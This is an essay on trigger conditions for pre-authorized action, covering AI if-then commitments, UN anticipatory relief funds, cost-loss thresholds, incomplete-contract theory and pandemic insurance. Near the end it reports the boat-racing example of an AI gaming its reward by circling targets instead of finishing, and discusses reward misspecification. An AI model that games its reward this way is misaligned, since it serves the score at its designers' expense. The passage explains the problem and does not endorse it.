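# How trigger conditions for pre-authorized action fail, and how to write better ones

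## What a trigger condition is and how it can go wrong

A trigger condition is a stated condition that, when met, permits or requires a pre-authorized action, which is an action someone approved in advance. Legislatures, aid agencies, insurers, central banks and companies all write them. For example, a relief fund pays out if the forecast chance of poor rains passes a set figure, and an AI company promises stronger security if its next model has a specified dangerous capability. The drafters decide beforehand whether the action would be justified, so that nobody has to argue about it again once the condition is met.

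A trigger condition can go wrong because its drafters write it for a future they have imagined, and what happens may be different. AI makes this problem pressing because the abilities of AI models may change faster than a legislature or a board can deliberate.

In AI policy, trigger conditions usually appear in if-then commitments. If a model is found to have capability X, its developer must have protective measures Y ready, and must hold back release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky explained these commitments at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the concept, had outlined the idea about a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The name comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which called on the major AI companies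 to make "if-then" commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes them as a key part of companies' safety frameworks.

### Why authorize an action in advance

Speed is the easiest benefit to measure. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund approves some relief projects before a disaster, then pays for them through an automated process once the trigger condition holds. When the fund first worked this way, for floods in Bangladesh in 2020, the relief agencies had authority to spend within four hours, according to the World Food Programme. In July 2024, flood alerts in the same country released $6.2 million in 16 minutes, as Alhassan reports. A trigger in Nepal released $3.4 million in six minutes, according to ReliefWeb. Relief can still be slow after a fast decision. When only about seven days remain before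 a flood, moving the money from the fund to the agencies and their partners can be the bottleneck, according to *Anticipatory action* (2022), by staff of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

Credibility is harder to achieve. An organization that publishes its trigger condition and planned response gives outsiders a standard to hold it to and gives its own staff a target. Karnofsky, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, describes the effect on staff in his 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that Anthropic's published policy led it to make its models more resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to answer dangerous requests) than they would otherwise have been. But Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it did, dropping what many readers had taken for a promise to pause development unilaterally if necessary. In the LessWrong discussion of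 the essay, one commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing under condition X if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work through policy, and that his writing on them had generally mentioned escape clauses. The objection seems right about credibility, even if Karnofsky is right about his own record. A trigger that an organization can easily repeal may still organize work and inform regulators, but it gives little assurance to anyone who doubts the organization's will to act on it.

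Trigger conditions can also be acceptable both to people who expect a dangerous capability next year and to people who never expect it. The first group expects the condition to bring protections soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing. The Carnegie Endowment primer and METR both make this argument. Agreement works best early, before a particular product and its revenue depend on whether the condition is met. Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure, once inside Anthropic, to declare that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause or slowdown, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Even when people agree early on what should follow from a condition, they can still fight over whether it has been met.

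### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts: the danger, a measurable proxy for it, the threshold the proxy must reach, the time window over which it must do so, the action this authorizes, and an expiry date, after which the authorization lapses unless someone renews it.

OCHA's *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026) describes a cholera trigger in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that has all six. Karnofsky's main example in the Carnegie primer, a commitment about AI models that could advise on weapons, has four of them.

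| Part | Cholera in the DR Congo | Weapons advice from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An unusually large outbreak that spreads further | Many more people able to make and release a chemical or biological weapon |
| Proxy | Weekly suspected cases, deaths, and cases per population in each health zone | Tests of what the model can do |
| Threshold | At least one indicator at "level 3", plus one confirmed case | The model could give a malicious novice a "substantial chance" of success, for instance over 10% |
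| Time window | Three consecutive weeks | None stated |
| Action released | $750,000 for health, water and sanitation work, up to four times | Release only where determined users reliably fail to get the advice; storage that terrorists are highly unlikely to breach; otherwise no release and no storage |
| Expiry | End of a two-year period | None stated |

Each indicator's level in the cholera trigger is calculated from how fast the indicator rose that week and how it compares with past data. Provinces where cholera is endemic have different cut-offs from the rest. The three-week window prevents one bad week, or one batch of late reports, from releasing the money. On 9 February 2026 the condition was met, and the fund released $750,000 (Anticipation Hub, *Anticipatory action supports people at risk of a cholera outbreak*, 2026).

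An expiry date gives the drafters a set date to fix their mistakes. The drought scheme for Guatemala in ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action* (2026) was approved in 2024 and renewed for 2026–2027 with an improved trigger. Karnofsky's example has no such date, though he warns that if-then commitments might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

The AI example also shows how much a proxy can differ from the danger it stands for. Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. (The 10% in the table is this person's chance of success with the model's help, not the probability that the model has the capability.) The ideal test would give a group of such people basic equipment and the model, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test, so testers use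 substitutes, each easier to run than the last but weaker evidence about weapons. They can have the novices work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert advise the novices and then check whether the model answers their questions as well as the expert did. Most often, at the time of the primer, they asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

Even a perfect test of a model's capabilities would measure only part of the danger. For example, tight controls on DNA synthesis might stop a novice even if the model had advised them well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an "imperfect proxy" for risk, but one that is easier to evaluate than risk itself.

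### Missed and false triggers

A trigger condition that is an imperfect proxy for the danger can fail in two ways. A missed trigger happens when the danger occurs but the condition is not met, so the authorization never takes effect. A false trigger happens when the condition is met but the danger is absent.

The weapons-advice example is open to both errors. A trigger can be missed because a model that seems incapable in tests turns out to be capable when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools. A trigger can be false because a model passed the tests only by memorizing similar problems from its training data. A model that fails simple biology questions is probably a poor weapons adviser, but passing them is little evidence that it is a good one. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue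 strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

Karnofsky's remedy is to add a buffer by putting the protections in place when tests suggest that the capability is near, rather than waiting until it is clearly present. This makes missed triggers rarer but false ones more common. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. OCHA's *Anticipatory action* observes that a trigger's parameters always reflect some judgment about this, even if the drafters haven't written it down.

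### Where the line should sit

Suppose the drafters can put a probability p on the danger being real. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss avoided by acting in time, after subtracting what the action costs. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

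With C = 10 and L = 200, the threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%. Twenty-one activations at exactly that probability would include, on average, one real danger and twenty false triggers. The false triggers would waste a total of 200, equal to the 200 saved by acting on the real danger, so the drafters should be indifferent at that probability and should act at any higher one.

Medicine has used the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above. Weather forecasters use C/L. In the cost-loss table published by the Australian research centre CAWCR, the user pays C for every action, needed or not, and suffers L only by failing to act before the event. L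 in that table is the whole loss, 210 in the example, while the 200 above is the loss minus the cost of acting, so the threshold is still 4.8%.

Suppose the drafters insist on 95% certainty. That threshold is correct only if needless action costs 19 times the loss avoided, which here would be 3,800 instead of 10. With the actual figures, not acting at a probability of 50% gives up an expected gain of 95, and not acting at 90% gives up 179. A few actions do warrant a threshold near certainty. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where the doctor wants to be almost sure. Drafters preparing for a catastrophe are usually closer to the malaria case, because the trigger was worth writing only because L is large relative to C.

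Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they saw in practice. Part of the explanation may be that people weigh harm and benefit differently. The calculation can include this difference. For example, a drafter who gives the harm of needless action triple weight gets a threshold of 30/230, or 13%, which is higher but still far from certainty.

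A better reason to hesitate in AI is that C, the cost of acting needlessly, may be large. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asks that mitigations reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying beneficial uses, and calls this a high bar. The threats he considers could do more than $10 billion of damage, or in some cases more than $100 billion. If a needless delay cost $5 billion, an invented figure, the threshold probability for acting would be 4.8% when timely action would avoid a $100 billion loss, and 33% when it would avoid a $10 billion loss. People who disagree about the size of the catastrophe will therefore disagree about the trigger, even when they accept the same formula.

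False triggers can also do harm beyond the wasted action. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, adds a compliance rate q, the probability that anyone acts on a warning. The expected cost after a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL, using the forecasters' L. At a 20% probability, the expected cost is 10 if everyone obeys the warning, 26 if half do, and 42 if no warning is given. If repeated false triggers lower q, drafters have some reason to set the threshold above C/(C + L). They have another reason if a better forecast will arrive before the deadline. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, adds the option of waiting to the cost-loss model. Waiting is worth much less when the danger moves fast.

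Planners can also lower C. OCHA selects relief work that does some good even after a false alarm, an approach it calls "no regrets". If needless action cost 2 instead of 10, the line in the example would drop to about 1%.

No instrument measures p directly, so a trigger has to rely on a proxy such as a test result. *When should the fire alarm go off* uses Bayes' rule to show that the best cut-off for the proxy depends on the danger's prior probability as well as the ratio of C to L. With C = 10 and L = 200 as before, and a prior of 1%, acting is worthwhile once the test result is about five times likelier if the danger is present than if it is absent. With a prior of 0.1%, the result has to be about fifty times likelier. This partly undermines the early agreement that if-then commitments promise, because people who disagree about how likely the danger is can sign the same commitment about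 capability X and still have good reason to want different test scores as the trigger.

### Four ways for the condition itself to fail

That arithmetic assumes that the drafters chose a sensible condition and only had to set the threshold. The condition itself can also be flawed, because no list of contingencies covers everything that might happen. It can be too narrow, so that the danger takes a form the wording does not cover. It can rest on a wrong forecast, so that it is met too late or never. It can be too vague, so that people with the same facts disagree about whether it has been met. And it can be easy to game, so that whoever the action would hurt keeps the proxy just under the threshold while the danger grows.

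Fixing one of these problems in a trigger often makes another worse. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, many from the leading AI companies, about "red lines", limits whose crossing should set off a large response. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in making them work. One, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score is precise, but it may miss a model that is dangerous in ways the benchmark does not test, and it gives a developer an exact number to stay under. Broader wording catches more forms of the danger but brings back the arguments about what counts. A lower threshold makes it harder to stay just beneath the limit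 but causes more false triggers.

Timing raises the same difficulty. One interviewee feared that thresholds set too early would handicap beneficial development and those set too late would be useless when needed. Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. Reporting avoids having to guess the right threshold years ahead, but it doesn't authorize any action, so whoever reads the report must still make the decision from scratch in whatever time is left.

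## Why no list of contingencies is ever complete

Economists and legal scholars have studied unlisted events for decades, mostly in private contracts. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in some possible circumstance. A complete contract would set the right action and payment for every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. These terms leave out some circumstances that matter to both sides. Neither side means the farmer to owe peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten ones.

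Trigger conditions have the same defect, though it is harder to notice. Suppose an agency may act if a test score passes 80. The rule covers every possible score, so it has no visible gap. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) defines a contract as incomplete if it fails to set different obligations for outcomes that call for them. A trigger that misses a dangerous event scoring 70 is incomplete in this sense, because the rule is the same for that event as for a harmless one.

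Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the three causes that economists usually give for gaps in contracts. Contingencies cost something to write down, courts cannot verify some of them, and the parties fail to foresee others.

### The cost of writing contingencies down

Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modelled contracts in which every added contingency has a cost. In a public authorization, each added clause takes political bargaining and the time of drafters and experts. Sensible drafters cover a contingency only if the benefit outweighs that effort.

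Suppose there are 1,000 independent contingencies, each with a 0.0005 probability of occurring in a given year. If one occurs and the text doesn't cover it, the loss is 100. Covering it costs 0.1. The expected loss from omitting it is 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 a year, which is half the cost of covering it, so the drafters of a one-year authorization are right to omit each of the 1,000. But the chance that at least one of them occurs during the year is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%.

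The drafters could not have done better by writing a longer list, because writing all 1,000 clauses would have cost 100 and saved an expected 50. An event the list didn't cover is therefore weak evidence of careless drafting.

The result depends on how long the text stays in force, because the drafters write a clause once while the risk recurs every year. Over two years, each omission carries an expected loss of 0.1, equal to the cost of writing the clause, and the chance of at least one surprise rises to 63%. Over ten years, the expected loss from each omission is 0.5, five times the cost of writing the clause. Annual expiry can hide this, because at each renewal the drafters compare that cost with only one year's risk, and omission looks right again. After nine renewals, they have taken on ten years of risk with a list that made sense for one. An expiry date helps to correct mistakes only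 if the people renewing the text ask how long it is likely to stay in force, counting future renewals.

The 39% chance of a surprise in any year assumes that the 1,000 events are independent. If one development could set them all off together, with the same probability of 0.0005, that chance would fall to 0.05%. The expected loss would still be 50, but the losses would all come at once and total 100,000. A long run of quiet years would then be little evidence of how good the list was.

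*Complexity and Contract* notes that in work like that of emergency-room doctors, who face varied and sometimes dangerous events, the number of contingencies grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation are enough to produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. Many combinations call for the same response, but the drafters have to think about them to find out which.

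*Rigidity, discretion and the cost of writing contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) describes two ways drafters can write less, rigidity and discretion. A contract is rigid if the parties' obligations don't vary enough with outside circumstances, and it leaves discretion if it doesn't describe their behaviour in enough detail. The cholera trigger in the DR Congo would be more rigid if it applied one cut-off to every province, and it would leave more discretion if it released money for "appropriate measures" instead of health, water and sanitation work. Rigidity is more likely to cause missed and false triggers because it affects when the action happens, while discretion affects what people do once they have the authority.

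The parties may also save effort by waiting. In *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (2008), Battigalli and Maggi model people who deal with each other repeatedly and can write contracts at any point, at a cost proportional to the detail. The parties can cover contingencies in advance or make a new deal as each situation arises. Waiting is often fine for a buyer and a regular supplier, but pre-authorized action exists for cases where the parties may not be able to make a new deal.

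High stakes may not lead drafters to write much more detail. Raising the stake in the example from 100 to anything above 200 would make every clause worth including, even in a one-year text, but Corrao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this holds more widely. Their model separates drafting costs, which the parties pay before anything happens, from the costs of producing evidence afterwards. The buyer in the model could distinguish every possible level of a contractor's effort at a finite, perhaps tiny, cost, but still does best with a coarse contract that distinguishes only a limited number of levels, provided there is some drafting cost. Large evidence costs alone do not make a coarse contract best.

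The reason is that the benefit of more precision shrinks faster than the cost of drafting it. Suppose a contract makes no distinctions within a range of effort levels of width t. As t gets small, the gain from adding a distinction in the middle shrinks roughly with the cube of t, while the drafting cost shrinks only with the square. Halving the range cuts the gain to an eighth and the cost to a quarter, so eventually another distinction isn't worth adding. Corrao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of distinctions that does not depend on the stakes, by which they mean how steeply the value of the deal rises with the contractor's action. They offer this as an explanation for why billion-dollar contracts still rely on phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith". Preparing for a disaster differs greatly from buying effort from a contractor, and a higher loss per missed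 event can justify more clauses. But the importance of a subject doesn't guarantee that a text about it is detailed.

### Facts that people can see but cannot prove

Drafters leave out some contingencies because including them would achieve nothing. Economists call a fact observable if the people involved can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to an outsider such as a court. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two managers who put effort into a shared venture. Each sees what the other has done but cannot prove it. Their benefits may also be impossible to prove, since a manager's perks, for example, need not show up in the firm's accounts. A contract that rewarded good effort would be unenforceable, so the managers don't write one. Tirole attributes a similar assumption to Hart and Moore (1988), in which a court can establish that a buyer and seller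 failed to trade but not whose fault it was.

Corrao and colleagues define proof precisely. If a contractor promised to do y but did x instead, the buyer can prove the breach only if x leaves some evidence that y could not have left. If all the evidence on record is consistent with y, the court must find for the contractor, even if both parties know about the breach.

The same test works for a trigger, with the danger in place of x and a harmless situation in place of y. Engineers at an AI company might become convinced, after weeks of working with a model, that it could guide a novice towards a biological weapon, when the only formal record is a set of quiz scores that a harmless model could also achieve. The engineers have observed the danger but cannot verify it to a regulator. Similarly, a nurse in a cholera ward may recognise an outbreak before the laboratory has confirmed a case, but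 the trigger in the DR Congo requires a confirmed case and three weeks of figures.

This is a large part of why drafters use proxies. They would often prefer to name the danger itself in the condition, but an agency that acted on such a condition might be unable to show afterwards that it had the authority. So they choose a condition they can prove, and accept the risk that it will be met when there is no danger or unmet when there is. They can reduce that risk by improving the evidence. Corrao and colleagues treat the evidence available to a court as something the parties design and pay for, and the same is true of test records, inspections and reporting systems. But better evidence doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to look for.

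### Events nobody thought of

The drafters could decide whether to cover each of the thousand contingencies in the example because each had a probability they could multiply by its stake. They can't do this for an event they never thought of, so they leave it out without judging whether it was worth including.

Tirole separates this from a milder problem, in which the parties foresee a contingency but cannot describe it. In one of his examples, a firm hires a research unit to produce an innovation. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance, because discovering it is the purpose of the research. But both sides know that if the research succeeds, one of several possible techniques will be worth a certain amount to the firm. They can therefore agree on a price for "whatever turns out to work" and describe it later.

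An authority preparing for a new disease is often in that position. It cannot describe the pathogen, but it can say how many deaths would justify closing schools. However, its plan to act on reported illness could fail if it had never considered that a disease might spread mainly through people without symptoms. The difference between these two cases matters for drafting, because people can make some provision for what they expect but cannot describe.

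Most drafters fall somewhere between these cases. They cannot name the event they have missed, but they know that lists like theirs have failed before. If, hypothetically, four of the last ten similar schemes had run into an emergency outside their terms, the drafters of the next one could reasonably estimate about a 40% chance that theirs would too. A general provision for surprises would then be worth including, even though the drafters still would not know which specific clause to add.

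A party that knows of a contingency the drafters have missed may keep quiet, because raising it would give away private information and reduce the value of the deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include this among the strategic reasons for incomplete contracts. A company advising on a safety trigger could have the same motive. If it knows of a danger that the proposed test would not detect, mentioning it invites a stricter trigger and reveals a weakness in the product. It is still sensible to consult the people who know the most, but their silence is poor evidence that the list is complete.

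### Who decides when the text does not cover the event

Grossman and Hart explain who decides what happens when a contract does not cover a situation. They divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those the contract assigns explicitly. Residual rights of control cover everything else, and they belong to the owner of the asset. In their example, a publisher has hired a printer for a set number of copies. The book sells better than expected and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether the run takes place.

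The two sides can still bargain. In an invented example, the extra run is worth 10,000 to the publisher and costs 4,000 to print, leaving a gain of 6,000 to share. If the printer owns the press and they split the gain equally, the publisher gets 3,000. If the publisher owns the press, she can order the run, pay the 4,000 and keep the whole 6,000. The books get printed in both cases, but ownership changes what people do beforehand. If demand for a second run depends on the publisher first spending 5,000 on promotion, she will spend it only if she owns the press. But if she owns it, the printer has less reason to invest in running it well. Grossman and Hart's general point is that one party gains residual rights only by taking them from another, and this always distorts somebody's incentives.

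When an event falls outside an authorization's terms, the outcome depends on who may act without it. Suppose a statute lets an agency halt a product's release if a named test gives a bad result, and a danger appears that the test does not measure. A public agency generally has only the powers that the law gives it, so it cannot halt the release. The company holds the residual right, meaning it needs no permission to continue, so the release goes ahead unless the company decides otherwise or the legislature passes a new law. Under a voluntary company policy, the company both writes the condition and controls everything the condition leaves out.

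The drafters could reverse the default by prohibiting release until the product has passed the required tests and an official has approved it. The official would then decide what to do about an unlisted danger. But harmless products that the drafters had also failed to imagine would have to wait for approval they should not have needed. Reversing the default therefore turns some missed triggers into false ones, even if the wording of the test stays the same.

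In Grossman and Hart's main model, a bad default does limited damage once a surprise occurs, because the parties can then renegotiate freely and will agree on the efficient action. The damage comes earlier, when one side is afraid to invest. The assumption of free renegotiation is the hardest one to apply to emergencies. If an uncovered event unfolds faster than the legislature can act, the default determines the outcome before anyone can renegotiate.

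Naming someone to decide can therefore be worth much more than lengthening the list. In the example of the 1,000 contingencies, suppose that a clause giving an official power over unlisted cases costs 5. Even if the official acts late, with poor information, and saves only half of each stake, the clause saves an expected 25 a year. For the same 5, the drafters could have written 50 specific clauses, which together would save 2.5 a year.

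But the official may also use the power when nothing is wrong. One needless use every four years, at a loss of 100 each time, would cancel the gain. In Grossman and Hart's discussion of takeovers, the new owner of a subsidiary would like to promise to intervene only where it helps, but cannot make the promise binding, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance. An emergency official has the same problem reassuring the public.

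Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, in *Satisficing Contracts*, reach a related result by assuming that deliberation takes time. The parties in their model can leave future transactions open and name who will decide them, so they don't have to think through everything at the start. This is attractive when the person in control will have time to think later. In a fast emergency, there is least time to think when the decision arrives, so drafters should do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand, even if an official makes the final decision. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also find that parties tend to settle conflicts up front by writing more complete initial contracts, which suggests that drafters should focus on the cases where people would otherwise fight.

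### Whether forecasting the payoffs is enough

Maskin and Tirole (1999) seriously challenged much of this theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. Economists had justified incomplete contracts by assuming that people cannot foresee or describe future events. The same economists also assumed that people choose contracts and investments rationally, which requires some idea of their possible gains and losses. Maskin and Tirole showed that, under certain conditions, parties who can forecast their possible payoffs and the probabilities of those payoffs need not be worse off because they cannot describe the physical events.

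For example, a buyer wants one unit of a good, but nobody yet knows which good will be the right one. The right one will be worth 100 to her, and any other will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a good once the facts are known, and lets the buyer accept it for 80 or reject it and pay nothing. She gains 20 by accepting the right good and would reject a useless one. Because the seller is paid only for the right good, the seller has a strong incentive to offer it, even though the contract doesn't describe it.

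More complicated cases need a way to stop the parties from lying about what has happened. Maskin and Tirole begin with a numerical contract that sets out the payoffs each side should receive for each pattern of possible payoffs. Later, one party announces which actions are feasible, what each is worth to both sides, and which one the contract therefore selects. The other party can challenge the announcement. Suppose the first party claims that an action is worth 10 to him, and the challenger thinks it is worth 15. She offers him a choice between the action and 12 in cash. If he takes the action, he reveals that it is worth at least 12 to him, and he pays a large fine for the lie. If the challenge fails, she pays a large fine instead. Because of these fines, the first party tells the truth and nobody needs to challenge. A further refinement lets the parties avoid listing all the possible actions.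 Normally, one of them names a single action and the other accepts it.

The argument holds only if the parties agree on the probabilities in advance and both learn the true situation afterwards. A court must also be able to check whether a proposed action is feasible, and the parties must have no need to treat two situations with the same payoffs differently.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the last requirement with a worker who makes a widget that comes out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody cares about the colour itself. If the parties can foresee the colours, they can pay the worker for a blue widget. If they can't, they have to tie his pay to quality, which exposes him to bad luck. Forecasting payoffs is not enough here, because the colour doesn't affect them but does show whether he worked hard. Regulators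 often want this kind of evidence, such as evidence of whether a company took proper care before an accident, and they have to think of it in advance.

### Renegotiation and complexity

The main dispute was over what happens if the parties can tear up the contract. Tirole illustrates the problem with his research example. Suppose the innovation is worth 100 to the firm and the contract sets a price of 80. The research unit succeeds, but the firm rejects the result as if it were useless. Both sides lose if they don't trade, so they renegotiate and, by assumption, split the gain equally, which means the firm pays 50 instead of 80. If the contract had set a price of 30, the research unit could have offered something useless, waited for the firm to reject it, and then bargained for 50 instead of 30.

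More elaborate contracts can do somewhat better, but Tirole shows that none of them can give the research unit more than half the value in this setting. If the researchers need a reward of 80 to work hard enough, the firm cannot credibly offer it. Being unable to describe the innovation is an obstacle only when the parties can renegotiate the original deal.

Maskin and Tirole replied that rational people should be able to prevent renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and carry it out before an arbitrator. They could also add a clause letting either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract, which would give each a reason to expose any secret deal. Oliver Hart pointed out that the parties might still get round the ban by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole also proved that renegotiation need not matter in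 many standard models if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. In that version, the fine for a failed challenge is a gamble, which hurts the person who pays it without giving the other side a reason to sabotage valid challenges.

In *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), Hart and Moore answered an earlier version of the critique with a model intended to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. According to Tirole's summary of this model and related work by Ilya Segal, the best contract may do no better than no contract at all when the parties can renegotiate and might trade any of a very large number of goods. Tirole's own example gets a similar result without a large number of goods, because the researcher's effort mainly benefits the other side.

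Neither side won outright. Maskin and Tirole themselves concluded that indescribable events are more likely to matter when renegotiation is possible, and they never claimed that drafting costs were unimportant in practice. They objected that economists lacked a good theory of people with limited foresight and were assuming what such a theory would conclude. For someone drafting a trigger, the useful part of the debate is the list of conditions under which foreseeing payoffs can replace foreseeing events.

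### Why public authorizations do not meet the conditions

Few of those conditions hold when a legislature authorizes action against a danger. The Maskin–Tirole method depends on the threat of large fines to make the people who know the payoffs report them truthfully. Most people whom a disaster would hurt are not parties to the authorization and cannot accept or reject anything. The official who decides on their behalf does not bear their losses, and no fine on that official could come close to matching those losses.

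The two sides also rarely have the same information. A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, even after something has gone wrong. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result extends to cases of unequal information, but do not prove it. People don't agree beforehand about the probabilities and losses, either.

Renegotiation can be too easy or too slow. When there is plenty of time, whoever made a commitment can weaken it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its scaling policy. A legislature can do the same to its own statute, and it has no arbitrator above it to enforce a promise never to amend. But when an unexpected danger is moving quickly, the legislature may be too slow to extend the authorization. The contract theorists mostly worried that renegotiation would be too easy, but public drafters have to worry about both problems.

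One could write a trigger directly in terms of payoffs, for instance by authorizing action against any event likely to cause more than a stated amount of damage. This avoids listing causes, and it is the most practical idea to come out of Maskin and Tirole's argument, but it can be hard to prove that such a trigger has been met. Corrao and colleagues point out that a party to a contract cannot normally establish a breach just by claiming a loss; a court wants evidence of what the other side did. Proof is even harder for a trigger meant to prevent harm, because the loss is only a forecast when the decision is made, and somebody has to be able to show that the forecast was reasonable.

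Governments already rely heavily on residual control. Tirole notes that the US State Department has the loose objective of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", with no list of the situations that might arise or how to respond to them. Legislatures run on voting rights and checks and balances instead of a schedule of decisions for every possible state of the economy. These arrangements can deal with events that nobody foresaw, but they leave the decision until the event happens, which pre-authorized action is supposed to avoid.

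When public bodies do write detailed terms, they may have reasons other than covering contingencies. Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz, in *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, used automated text analysis to compare contracts in regulated industries under public scrutiny with private contracts between firms. The public contracts were longer and had more rigid, rule-based clauses, and the parties renegotiated them through formal amendments. Rigid clauses became more frequent where politics was more competitive and as elections approached. Moszoro and colleagues interpret this as officials protecting themselves against political opponents. If they are right, the length of a public authorization is a poor guide to how many dangers it covers, because some clauses may be there to protect the people who signed it.

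### From contracts to the goals of AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI agents. The designer of an agent often specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The reward function is like a contract in which the designer is the employer and the AI is the worker, and it is incomplete for similar reasons. Designers fail to think of some situations, choose not to spend effort on others, and don't know how to express some of what they want in a form that a machine can learn. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

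From this they conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for an imperfect specification instead of treating each failure as a slip. They acknowledge that AI differs from ordinary contracts in that a human worker has his own interests, whereas an AI system in principle gets its goals from the designer. But once the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, the system can earn a high reward at the designer's expense, and the two are in conflict much as an employer and a worker might be. The score of 80 in the earlier example can fail in the same way, since it also stands in for something the drafters could not write down.

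The farmer and the buyer can leave the hurricane out of their contract because law and custom supply the missing terms, and both know roughly what those terms are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way, by drawing on the norms of the society around them.

Trigger conditions get less of this help. A court can draw on long experience of failed harvests to decide what the farmer and buyer would have wanted, but for the first event of its kind there may be no settled expectation to apply. A ruling may also come too late. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts that the parties leave incomplete on purpose, expecting an adjudicator with better information to fill them in later. That can work for a dispute about peas, where a court can award the money a year afterwards, but if a court decides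 a year late that an agency had the power to prevent a disaster, the agency has already lost the chance to use it.

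## Triggers too narrow for the event that happens

A trigger can miss an event even when its drafters named that kind of event in the text. The World Bank's pandemic insurance covered Ebola by name, but it paid nothing when an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed about 1,700 people in a year, because the disease had not spread in the way the trigger required.

Insurers call this problem basis risk, the risk that a payout tied to a proxy does not match the actual loss. Conventional insurance has little of it, because an adjuster examines the damage and the insurer pays for the loss. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as a death count or the air pressure in a storm, reaches an agreed figure. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) reports that it can pay within days or weeks,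 while conventional insurance may take months or years. But the measurement can differ from the loss, so basis risk includes missed triggers, false triggers and payouts of the wrong size.

### What happens when conditions are joined

Triggers often become too narrow because they join several reasonable conditions with "and". Suppose a trigger has four conditions, and each holds in 80% of real emergencies. If the conditions are independent, all four hold together in 41% of emergencies (0.8⁴). A committee that reviewed the conditions one at a time could approve each of them and still create a trigger that misses most emergencies. With seven such conditions, the figure falls to 21%. For all seven to hold together in 80% of emergencies, each would have to hold in about 97%.

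Real conditions are rarely independent. For example, an outbreak that kills many people is also more likely to cross a border. If each of the four conditions failed in 20% of emergencies, the trigger would work in 80% of emergencies if those failures all coincided, but in only 20% if they never overlapped. How much harm an extra condition does therefore depends on how often it fails when all the others are met.

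Drafters keep adding conditions because the same multiplication reduces false triggers. If each of the four conditions holds in 20% of harmless events, a trigger with one condition fires in one harmless event out of five, while a trigger that requires all four fires in one out of 625.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after donors responded slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In June 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged a further $105 million of cover through derivatives (World Bank, 2017). Bondholders received interest, but if an outbreak met the trigger, they would lose some or all of their money to the world's poorest countries and the agencies helping them. Donor governments paid the premiums. The facility also had a smaller "cash window", which a steering body could spend at its discretion.

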